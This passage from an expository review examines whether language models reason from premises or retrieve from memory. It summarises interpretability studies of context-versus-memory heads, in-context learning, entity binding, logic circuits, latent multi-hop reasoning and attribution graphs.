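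*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on newly written syllogisms. Both did better when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. They tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its logical form. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the judgments of most people and several of the models depended more on form. The models also tended to make mistakes on the same items as people, even after the researchers controlled for believability and validity.

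The bias depends on how hard the problem is. In one example from an easier task, people and models had to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". They nearly always chose correctly on this task, and content had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. The Wason selection task was harder. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but people often choose 3. People find the same puzzle easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped people and clearly helped three of the five models. The people in their study did no better than chance overall, and the models generally did better.

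A test for inference in data like these should compare valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions are equally believable, because overall accuracy mixes the effect of logical form with the effect of belief. In the 1983 results, people accepted 90% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so validity could raise acceptance by at most ten percentage points. Unbelievable conclusions leave more room for a difference. Made-up words remove the effect of belief almost entirely. When Lampinen and colleagues used them, they found only a slight tendency to answer "valid" and some sensitivity to logical form.

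All these models are older than the first reasoning models, so the size of the bias may have changed. The bias also appears outside syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work in which Balappanawar and colleagues found content effects across several rules of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not".

### Where context and memory compete inside the network

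A model's answer alone shows whether it used the prompt or its memory. Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that determine which source it uses. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each of which independently draws information from earlier positions.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could complete every fact correctly when the prompt didn't include the false statement, so the true answer was always available in memory. It repeated the false answer 96% of the time.

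They then applied the logit lens to each head to see whether it raised the score of "Google" or of "Apple". Several heads in the later layers copied "Google" forward. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect in favor of "Apple". They mostly attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention of these two heads to that word by five, the true answer won 50% of the time instead of 4%. A similar change to three heads in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, raised the figure from 30% to 50%. In these cases, then, the models answered "from memory" largely because they suppressed copying from the prompt.

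The GPT-2 small results don't establish that every model has fixed heads for context and memory, because GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and all the prompts had the same simple form. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between context and memory changes slightly. An intervention on a head may therefore work on one set of prompts and fail on another.

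Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a more general control. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of prompts that were identical except for an instruction to use the context or to ignore it. If the context gives London as the capital of France, the correct answers are "London" and "Paris" respectively. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both answers right. They trained the model on this task, then used activation patching to find where the instruction took effect. Copying the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 from one run to the other was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the context became probable only after about layer 24, which suggests that the network selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

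They then searched the activations after layer 16 for a single direction that carries this choice. If h is the list of activations at the last token and u is a list of the same size with length 1, the intervention is:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The middle term removes the part of h along the direction u, and the last term puts in a chosen amount, c, leaving the rest of h unchanged. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, setting c to 6 made the model answer from the context, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. The model got both answers right for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when the prompt stated the instruction.

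Minder and colleagues chose u because it flipped the answers, so its success on the model where they found it is not very surprising. Its success in the version of Llama that they hadn't trained on the task, with 73% of pairs correct, is stronger evidence. The versions of Llama that did best on the task also separated the two instructions most clearly along u. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral models.

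### Following the prompt may still be copying

A model can control whether it answers from the prompt or from memory without making any inference. If it reads "the capital of France is London" and answers "London", it has only copied a word from the prompt. The direction that Minder and colleagues found works best when the answer can be copied like this. In one of their tasks, the model has to evaluate an expression such as (5 + 1)/2 after the context has redefined all or part of it. If the context includes (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model can copy the 7. If it includes 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to divide 8 by 2 to get 4. The models generally did better when the context contained the answer.

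In the running example, the answer appears nowhere in the problem, so the model can't copy it. The one-step version of Fakepedia does allow copying, because the false answer usually appears in the paragraph. The two-step version is a better test, and Mistral 7B followed the paragraph only 60% of the time there, compared with 92% in the one-step version. But the answer "France" appears in the Tunis example, so a model could pick it without connecting the two claims. To rule out copying, a test needs an answer that is absent from the prompt, or several candidate answers that can be told apart only by combining the right premises. Mechanistic studies can also trace the circuits that combine the premises.

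### What the training documents contribute

A model that uses the prompt also uses its training, if only to know how to divide. To find out what it takes from training, one could in principle remove a document from the training data, train the model again, and see how the probability of its answer changes. Repeating this for millions of documents is out of the question. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

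influence of document x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of its output, and L is its prediction error on the document. The last term measures how much a small change in each weight would change that error. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights, which affects how far they would move if the document counted for more in training. The first term measures how that move would change the output's log-probability. A score of 1 means the log-probability would rise by an estimated 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

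Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, which asked for two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured how much five million documents influenced the whole text, including those steps. The documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, came from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

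For the factual questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they almost never found it with the smaller model and never with the larger, even when they counted separate documents that each contained one step. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, though, they did find answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents.

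The documents that ranked high instead often contained a method. With the smaller model, the 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions. With the larger model, they did for all 20. A document that influenced the response to one slope question also tended to influence responses to others with different numbers. This pattern mostly disappeared when Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. They say that some of the pattern came from the formatting of the steps.

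Inference can use a learned method. A person who works out a slope from two given points normally remembers the formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), from school, but the conclusion still depends on the points. The working test allows methods from any source, and the slope formula, unlike 6ab − 142 in the running example, is general enough to work for any two points with different x-values.

Kambhampati could reply that this is still approximate retrieval. Many of the influential documents contained similar arithmetic with other numbers, and a model might adapt a remembered solution without having a general procedure. The results are evidence against retrieval of particular answers, but much weaker evidence against this kind of adaptation. Influence scores also measure only which documents made the model's text more probable, not what computation the model performed.

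The method also has gaps. The five million documents are a small sample of the training data, and the mathematical answers might have depended on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. They also held the attention weights fixed, although a model uses attention to draw information from the prompt. They chose mathematical tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%, so the results describe simple problems that the models had largely mastered. Ruis and colleagues accept that a model may still retrieve an answer if it appears often enough in the training data.

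## How a model combines facts given only in the prompt

A model that learned a method in training still has to apply it to the facts in the prompt. The prompt may state these facts, as in the running example, or contain worked examples that show the model what to do.

### Learning from examples

Given the prompt "great film: positive; dull plot: negative; a joy to watch:", most language models continue with "positive", although the prompt doesn't name the task and the models' weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Some explanations of it involve very little inference, even though it looks like working out a rule from examples.

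Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model recognises a task it already learned in training. The examples change how probable the model finds each known task, or concept, and its answer averages over them:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose there are two candidate concepts. "Positive" has a probability of 0.9 under one, judging sentiment, and 0.2 under the other. If both concepts are equally likely, the overall probability of "positive" is 0.55. If further examples raise the probability of the sentiment concept to 0.95, the probability of "positive" rises to about 0.87. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from a known set of concepts. The networks could then pick up a task from examples, but failed when the examples came from a concept outside that set.

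Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels in a prompt's examples need to be correct. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive review might be labeled "negative", and tried this on 12 models, including GPT-3. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. The models gained more from seeing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. If we count the labels as premises, these answers fail the test of premise dependence. The models still infer which task to perform, but they perform it with a skill they already had.

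Random labels don't contain a consistent rule, though, so a model can reasonably fall back on a familiar task. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead, calling every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". A model that follows these examples should score well below 50% when graded on the true labels. The largest models did, so their answers depended on the premises in the prompt, while smaller models mostly kept to the usual meanings. But the new rule was a small change to an old one, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether the network first identified the sentiment and then swapped the label.

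Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network responsible. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "qf lu" appears in the prompt and "qf" appears again later, the head attends to "lu" and raises its score as the next token. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form during training around the time models abruptly get better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models took away much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads are general in that they work for arbitrary tokens, but they only copy. In the running example, an induction head could find the 51 that follows "ab =" but couldn't work out da.

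Eric Todd and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads produce a compact summary of the task, which the researchers called a function vector. They averaged the outputs of these heads over many prompts that illustrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they added the average to the activations for a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task. A function vector is an intermediate result that affects the answer, but it may only select a skill the model already has. The model must have learned during training that the opposite of "tall" is "short", because an example such as "hot: cold" doesn't provide that information.

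Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed how a network could learn a new rule within a forward pass. Suppose the prompt gives n pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow the rule y = wx, with w unknown, and then a new x. Gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train networks, could start from w = 0 and change w to reduce the squared error on the examples. After one step of size η, the prediction is:

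prediction = (η/n) × (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) × x

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, the sum is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, and the prediction for x = 3 is (0.4 / 2) × 10 × 3 = 6, which is correct. A simplified attention layer can compute this because attention adds up information from earlier positions, weighted by how well each one matches the current position. Networks trained on many such problems behaved much as the formula predicts.

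This account is the closest to inference from the given examples. The prediction depends on every pair, and the method works for any w, although the network can compute the sum without representing w separately. Ordinary language models probably don't work this way. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) found that showing a language model examples had different effects from training it on them by gradient descent. For instance, the two methods differed in how much the order of the examples mattered.

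### Keeping facts attached to the right names

When a prompt states several facts, the model has to keep track of which value belongs to which name, a task researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name the city where Bob lives, a model has to get his connection to Thailand from the prompt and recall that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand.

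They proposed that the network adds a matching label to the activations of both members of a pair. For the second pair:

- activations at "Bob" = representation of Bob + second label for people
- activations at "Thailand" = representation of Thailand + second label for countries

The researchers estimated the difference between the two country labels by comparing average activations at the first and second countries over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the first country's activations in LLaMA-30b and subtracted it from the second's. If the proposal is right, this should swap the labels and make the model connect Alice with Thailand.

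Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the people's labels instead had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels, which should restore the original pairs, brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the result.

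The labels also worked across tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in the capitals task with labels estimated from other tasks. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy and labels from one about fruit gave 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random ones. Labels from a task using short biographies gave only 47%. The binding process is therefore fairly general but not universal. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

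Two or three pairs make for an easy test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20. They wanted to know what information the model uses when it looks up the answer, so they wrote pairs of prompts in which each possibility would lead to a different word. A shortened version looks like this:

- Original prompt: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
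- Second prompt: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activations at the last token from the run on the second prompt into the run on the original. The model should now answer "jam" if these activations encode "the second pair on the list", "ale" if they encode "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if they point directly to the word "pie".

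All three kinds of information mattered. In the model Gemma-2-2B, place on the list largely determined the answer for pairs near the beginning and end. For pairs in the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model often chose a word from a neighbouring pair. A formula combining all three kinds of information matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using place alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming every word on the list was equally likely (0.50).

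A model may therefore use a premise correctly when it comes first but confuse it with the one next to it when it comes tenth. Even if a model's answers depend on the premises in a short prompt, they may not in a long one.

### Following a chain of variables

In the running example, da depends on ab. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies a simpler kind of dependence, without arithmetic. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the network has to give the value of w. Each program had 17 lines, including other chains of variables as distractions, and finding the answer took up to four steps. Wu and colleagues trained a small 37.8-million-parameter network on 450,000 of these programs, and it answered more than 99.9% of new ones correctly.

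To trace the computation, they changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from 2 to 7, and then applied activation patching to one layer and position at a time. Wherever this made the network answer 7, the activations carried the value. A few attention heads moved the value from one line of the chain to the next in successive layers. One head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network had not learned an entirely separate operation for each step.

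They also found that the network represented numbers and variable names along different directions in its activations. Swapping only the part that represented the number changed the answer as predicted 92.17% of the time, and swapping the part that represented the name did so 87.08% of the time. These results meet the condition of intermediate use well. In four-step programs, however, the researchers lost the signal after the second step.

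The same network also used a shortcut. Early in training it learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy from about 12% to 56%. It later learned to follow chains but kept the first-line shortcut. For programs whose answer was on the first line, copying activations at the final position after only one layer changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The number had moved directly to the final position without passing along the chain. The network's 99.9% accuracy did not show that it solved some programs differently from others.

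### Applying rules to facts

Logic problems require a model to choose a rule and apply it to the right facts. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), Hou, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to find such steps inside a network. They started from a reasoning tree, a diagram of which pieces of information must be combined and in what order. For example, one can find the third smallest number in a list by finding the three smallest numbers and then taking the largest of those.

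Hou and colleagues used a method called MechanisticProbe to try to recover the tree from the network's attention patterns. They applied it to GPT-2 on the task of finding the k-th smallest number, and to LLaMA on two sets of reasoning questions in ordinary language. For most examples, the attention patterns contained information about the tree. They concluded that the models often reason in several steps. But attention patterns only show where a network draws information from, and the answer might not depend on that information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention.

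*A Implies B* (2024) reports interventions of this kind on Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models. A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. The task is to find the truth value of C. After seeing several solved examples, the models write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here "A is true". The main analysis focuses on the first token, "A", because the model must already have found the right rule and fact to choose it. Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time and Mistral-7B about 70%.

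The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first token from A to D. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads from the changed run into the original run to find the heads that shifted the model's preference towards D. They found 13 such heads in Gemma-2-9B. To check whether these 13 were enough, they ran the original prompt with all other heads held at their values from the changed prompt. The model's preference for A over D kept 94% of its normal strength.

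The 13 heads fall into four groups. The table shows the score when the researchers left out one group at a time. A score of 1 is the normal preference for the right token, and −1 is an equally strong preference for the wrong one.

| Group left out | What the group does | Preference for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.94 |
| Rule-locating heads | Find the rule that the question is about | −0.97 |
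| Rule-moving heads | Carry that information to where the answer begins | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing heads | Attend to the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision heads | Attend to the token that the model should write | −1.11 |

A and D belong to different rules, so the 94% figure mainly shows that these heads find the right rule. To choose A over B, the model also has to determine which of the two is true. A separate experiment tested this by swapping the truth values in the facts, and the fact-processing heads had the strongest effect. The main analysis stops at the first token, so it is more informative about how the network finds its premises than about how it concludes that C is true.

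The heads were active mainly after the model had processed the question, so the model apparently doesn't infer from the rules and facts that C is true before then.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar sequence of stages in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, across several types of rule and numbers of steps. It analysed only the problems that the models solved, which were about 75% of the total for Qwen3 and 35–40% for the other two families. The stages therefore describe successful reasoning and don't explain why the models often failed.

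### Working with abstract patterns

Rules can also apply to items whose meaning is irrelevant. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. In the ABA pattern, the examples might be "cat dog cat" and "sun tree sun", so "pen road" should continue with "pen". In the ABB pattern, the last two words match. Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so associations between them didn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

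They found evidence for three stages:

1. In early layers, what they call symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. At the second "cat", they attend to the first one and pass on its place in the example, with much less information about which word it is. In effect, the network records that the third item has the role of A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the roles of the final words in the examples and predict that the missing word also has the role of A.
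3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example, which is "pen".

The main intervention separates a word's role from its identity. One prompt contains "cat dog cat" (an ABA pattern) and ends with "pen road", and another contains "dog cat cat" (ABB) and ends with "road pen". The correct answer to both is "pen". The third word of the example is "cat" in both prompts, but its role is A in the first and B in the second. Yang and colleagues copied the activations at that word from the second prompt's run into the first. The answer should stay the same if the activations contain only the word's identity, but change to "road" if they contain its role, because the model would then treat "pen road" as the start of an ABB pattern. The scores shifted towards "road", as the role account predicts, although neither prompt alone would lead to that answer.

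The model also needed these heads. As the researchers removed the most important heads of each type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to cause a similar drop.

Across the network, the scores used to identify symbolic induction heads correlated only weakly with those for ordinary induction heads (0.13) but strongly with those for heads that produce function vectors (0.82). For this task, a function vector therefore seems to carry a rule that the model worked out from the examples, and not only a pointer to a stored skill.

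Yang and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models are approximate retrieval engines. I think they are right about this task, because the mechanism works on roles, responds to the examples and doesn't need familiar words. But they tested only two very simple patterns, and Kambhampati could still argue that models handle more complicated problems by retrieval. The heads' outputs also kept some information about the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest might help explain why an argument's content affects models' judgements of its logic.

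### When the second step is unfamiliar

Mechanisms like these may not work for every combination of facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 artificial facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. The network stored these facts in its weights rather than reading them from a prompt, but the experiment shows how a network can learn to combine facts in some cases but not others.

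The training data also included 273,600 two-step questions, all built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. After long training, the network could answer new two-step questions built from the 95%. It also made progress on questions whose first step used a fact from the 5%. When the second step used such a fact, accuracy stayed close to chance, however long the training continued.

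By layer 5, the network had usually identified the bridge entity, the item that links the two steps. It also came to represent this entity consistently across facts. Zhang and colleagues could replace the activations for a bridge entity with activations for the same entity taken from a different fact, and the network still gave the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. The upper layers were therefore never trained to look up the unpractised facts, which they must do in a two-step question because the lower layers handle the first step. The researchers then trained a network to run the same four layers twice, so the layers that looked up the first fact could also look up the second. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the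 second step used an unpractised fact, and to 84% when both steps did.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) found that networks with repeated layers still made many mistakes on unfamiliar combinations. It traced the problem to the activations for the bridge entity, and a simple change to them almost eliminated the difference in performance between familiar and unfamiliar combinations without further training. This diagnosis is compatible with the previous one, since in both cases one part of the computation produced an intermediate result in a form that the next part couldn't use properly. These networks had learned all the facts but didn't meet the condition of generality.

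*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports very poor results on a simple two-step task using facts in the prompt, even though these should be easier to combine because every layer can attend to them. The model had to follow a link from one person to another and then find a birth year, with three people to choose from. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Changing the wording, the format of the answer or the type of fact didn't help.

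Wu and colleagues trained a network about 200 times smaller that followed four-step chains almost perfectly. They trained it only on such chains, so the poor results are probably due more to a lack of suitable training than to the number of parameters. A trillion training tokens is also modest by current standards, and we can't infer from these results how today's strongest models would do.

### From small networks to large ones

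A small network trained on a single task shows what a transformer can learn, but a large language model trained on general text may solve the same task differently. In *A Implies B*, the researchers also trained three-layer networks on their logic problems and expected the large models to work similarly. The small networks were almost perfectly accurate, but they mixed the steps together, and a partial answer was already readable after the second layer. The large models were less accurate but used separate groups of heads for separate steps.

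Gemma-2-27B had the same four groups of heads as Gemma-2-9B, but some of its fact-processing heads affected the output directly instead of working through the decision heads. It also had heads that responded to the words "and" and "or". This second difference may come partly from the test, since the researchers gave the larger model problems with both words but analysed the smaller one only on problems with "or".

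Other findings hold over a wider range of model sizes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that nine models, from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, use the same mixture of three ways to look up an answer. Feng and Steinhardt found binding labels in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and their interventions worked better on larger models. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on an abstract pattern task also develop symbol abstraction heads.

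The evidence so far suggests that small and large models share general operations, such as labelling pairs and tracking roles, more often than they share complete circuits. Researchers should therefore treat a circuit found in a small model as a hypothesis about larger ones and test it by repeating the intervention on them. This requires access to the model's weights, which are public for all the large models in these experiments. If the weights are private, only the developer can run the test.

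## Inference inside the network with no written steps

When a model has to answer at once, it can't write down an intermediate result and read it back, so any steps have to take place in its activations. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Most tests of it use facts stored in the model instead of facts from the prompt. For example, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is called the bridge entity, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

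A correct answer is weak evidence that the network took both steps. Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents about Texas, so a model may have learned to link them directly. Researchers have tried to rule out this shortcut by checking whether the network represents the bridge entity, Texas, and by choosing questions where a direct link is unlikely.

### Early searches for the bridge entity

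Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested 45,595 prompts on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity, the answer to the first step, is Stevie Wonder. To detect that step, they applied the logit lens at the end of the singer's description and read the score of the first token of his name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", by another singer. If the network had identified Stevie Wonder, the score should be higher with "Superstition". The original prompt gave the higher score in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

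To test the second step, they pushed the activations in the direction that most increased this score:

x′ = x + α∇R(x)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, R(x) is the score for the bridge entity, and α is the size of the push. The second test was whether a tiny push made the model's predictions more like those for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for about 60% of prompts, again compared with 50% by chance. Both tests succeeded for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

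The tests record only the direction of each change and count a tiny increase as much as a large one, so the 40% is not the share of questions that the models answered by reasoning. The two effects also coincided about as often as they would if they were independent, since 70% of 60% is 42%. Results varied widely by type of question. With the largest model, 12 of the 52 types met the researchers' threshold for strong evidence of both steps, while others showed almost none. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second. However, Yang and colleagues examined only one route through one layer at a time, so they may have underestimated how often the models combined facts.

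In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for where in the network each step happens. They started with 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and removed those that a model could answer from only part of the question. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" might just be naming a famous spouse, and one that gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" might have linked the song directly to Ono. For each of six models, they compared a few hundred questions that the model answered correctly with a few hundred that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

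The experiment used a method called Patchscopes, which copies the model's activations into a separate prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever they represent. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, when the model answered correctly, "John Lennon" first became readable at the end of the song's title, at around layer 8 on average. "Yoko Ono" became readable at the end of the prompt, at around layer 17. Other tests, such as blocking attention between the two positions, indicated that information passed from the title to the end of the prompt mainly in the middle layers.

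In most of the models, the bridge entity appeared later when the answer was wrong. Biran and colleagues suspected that the second step was starting too late, in layers that couldn't supply the fact it needed. They tested this by back-patching, or copying activations from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and letting the forward pass continue. The model can then use the earlier layers again to look up a fact. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position, without further training. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that running the same layers twice helped their small network.

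The upper figure is a best case, though. The researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer network has 496 such pairs. Some of the repairs may have been luck, and a user would not know in advance which pair to choose.

### Questions without a shortcut

The filter in Biran and colleagues' study catches a model that ignores part of a question, but not one that memorised the whole combination. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used a stricter rule that excluded any question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training text. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Many documents mention both Johansson and the United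 States, so a model could give the right answer without working out the year. Shortcuts may still remain under this rule, because researchers rarely have access to a model's full training data and have to estimate which items appeared together.

Teaching a model invented facts gives much firmer control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts, then asked them two-step questions. The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out the steps but failed when they had to answer without writing steps, which is known as the two-hop curse. They could still answer without written steps when one fact was invented and the other was real.

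Suppose a model is trained on the fact that an invented woman's favourite country is Portugal, and is then asked for the capital of her favourite country. No document links her to Lisbon, so a model that reliably gives the right answer must have combined the new fact with one it already knew. The failure to combine two invented facts is harder to explain. A bridge entity may need to appear in many different facts, or in other two-step questions, before the network can use it to link two facts. Zhang and colleagues' network needed to see the bridge entity in other two-step questions.

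Newly taught facts may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, so *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) returned to real facts but combined them in unusual ways. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. The models had to give the answer with no other words before it.

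Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 17% and 5%. Filler tokens raised these scores, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The results date from January 2026, and newer models may do better.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately, but it correctly answered 99.7% of the single questions, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could write out its reasoning.

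Looking up facts one after another seems much harder than looking them up at the same time. Gemini 3 Pro was right 86.7% of the time when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. The network can find both numbers in the same layers and then add them. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, Gemini was right only 36% of the time, even with filler. We would expect this if each look-up uses some of a fixed number of layers.

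The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt got around this by starting the model's answer for it and counting any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is slightly less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the results.

### Tracing individual answers

These tests can show that a model combined facts, but not how it did so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that their company, Anthropic, had released in 2024. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the part of each layer that processes every position separately. The substitute has 30 million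 features, units that are usually inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they then built an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the output:

1. They ran the prompt with the features in place of the neurons. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
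2. They worked backwards from the output token, calculating how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output, and discarded those that contributed little.
3. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.
4. They suppressed or activated these groups in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The interventions are essential because the graph itself describes the substitute, not Claude.

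The graph for the Dallas prompt contained the two expected steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

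They then changed Dallas to Oakland in the prompt to find the features for California. On the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used this shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The researchers also found an unstated intermediate conclusion in a medical problem. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers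 suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders, which the network had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

Some of the operations were general enough to work across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. In all three cases, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question.

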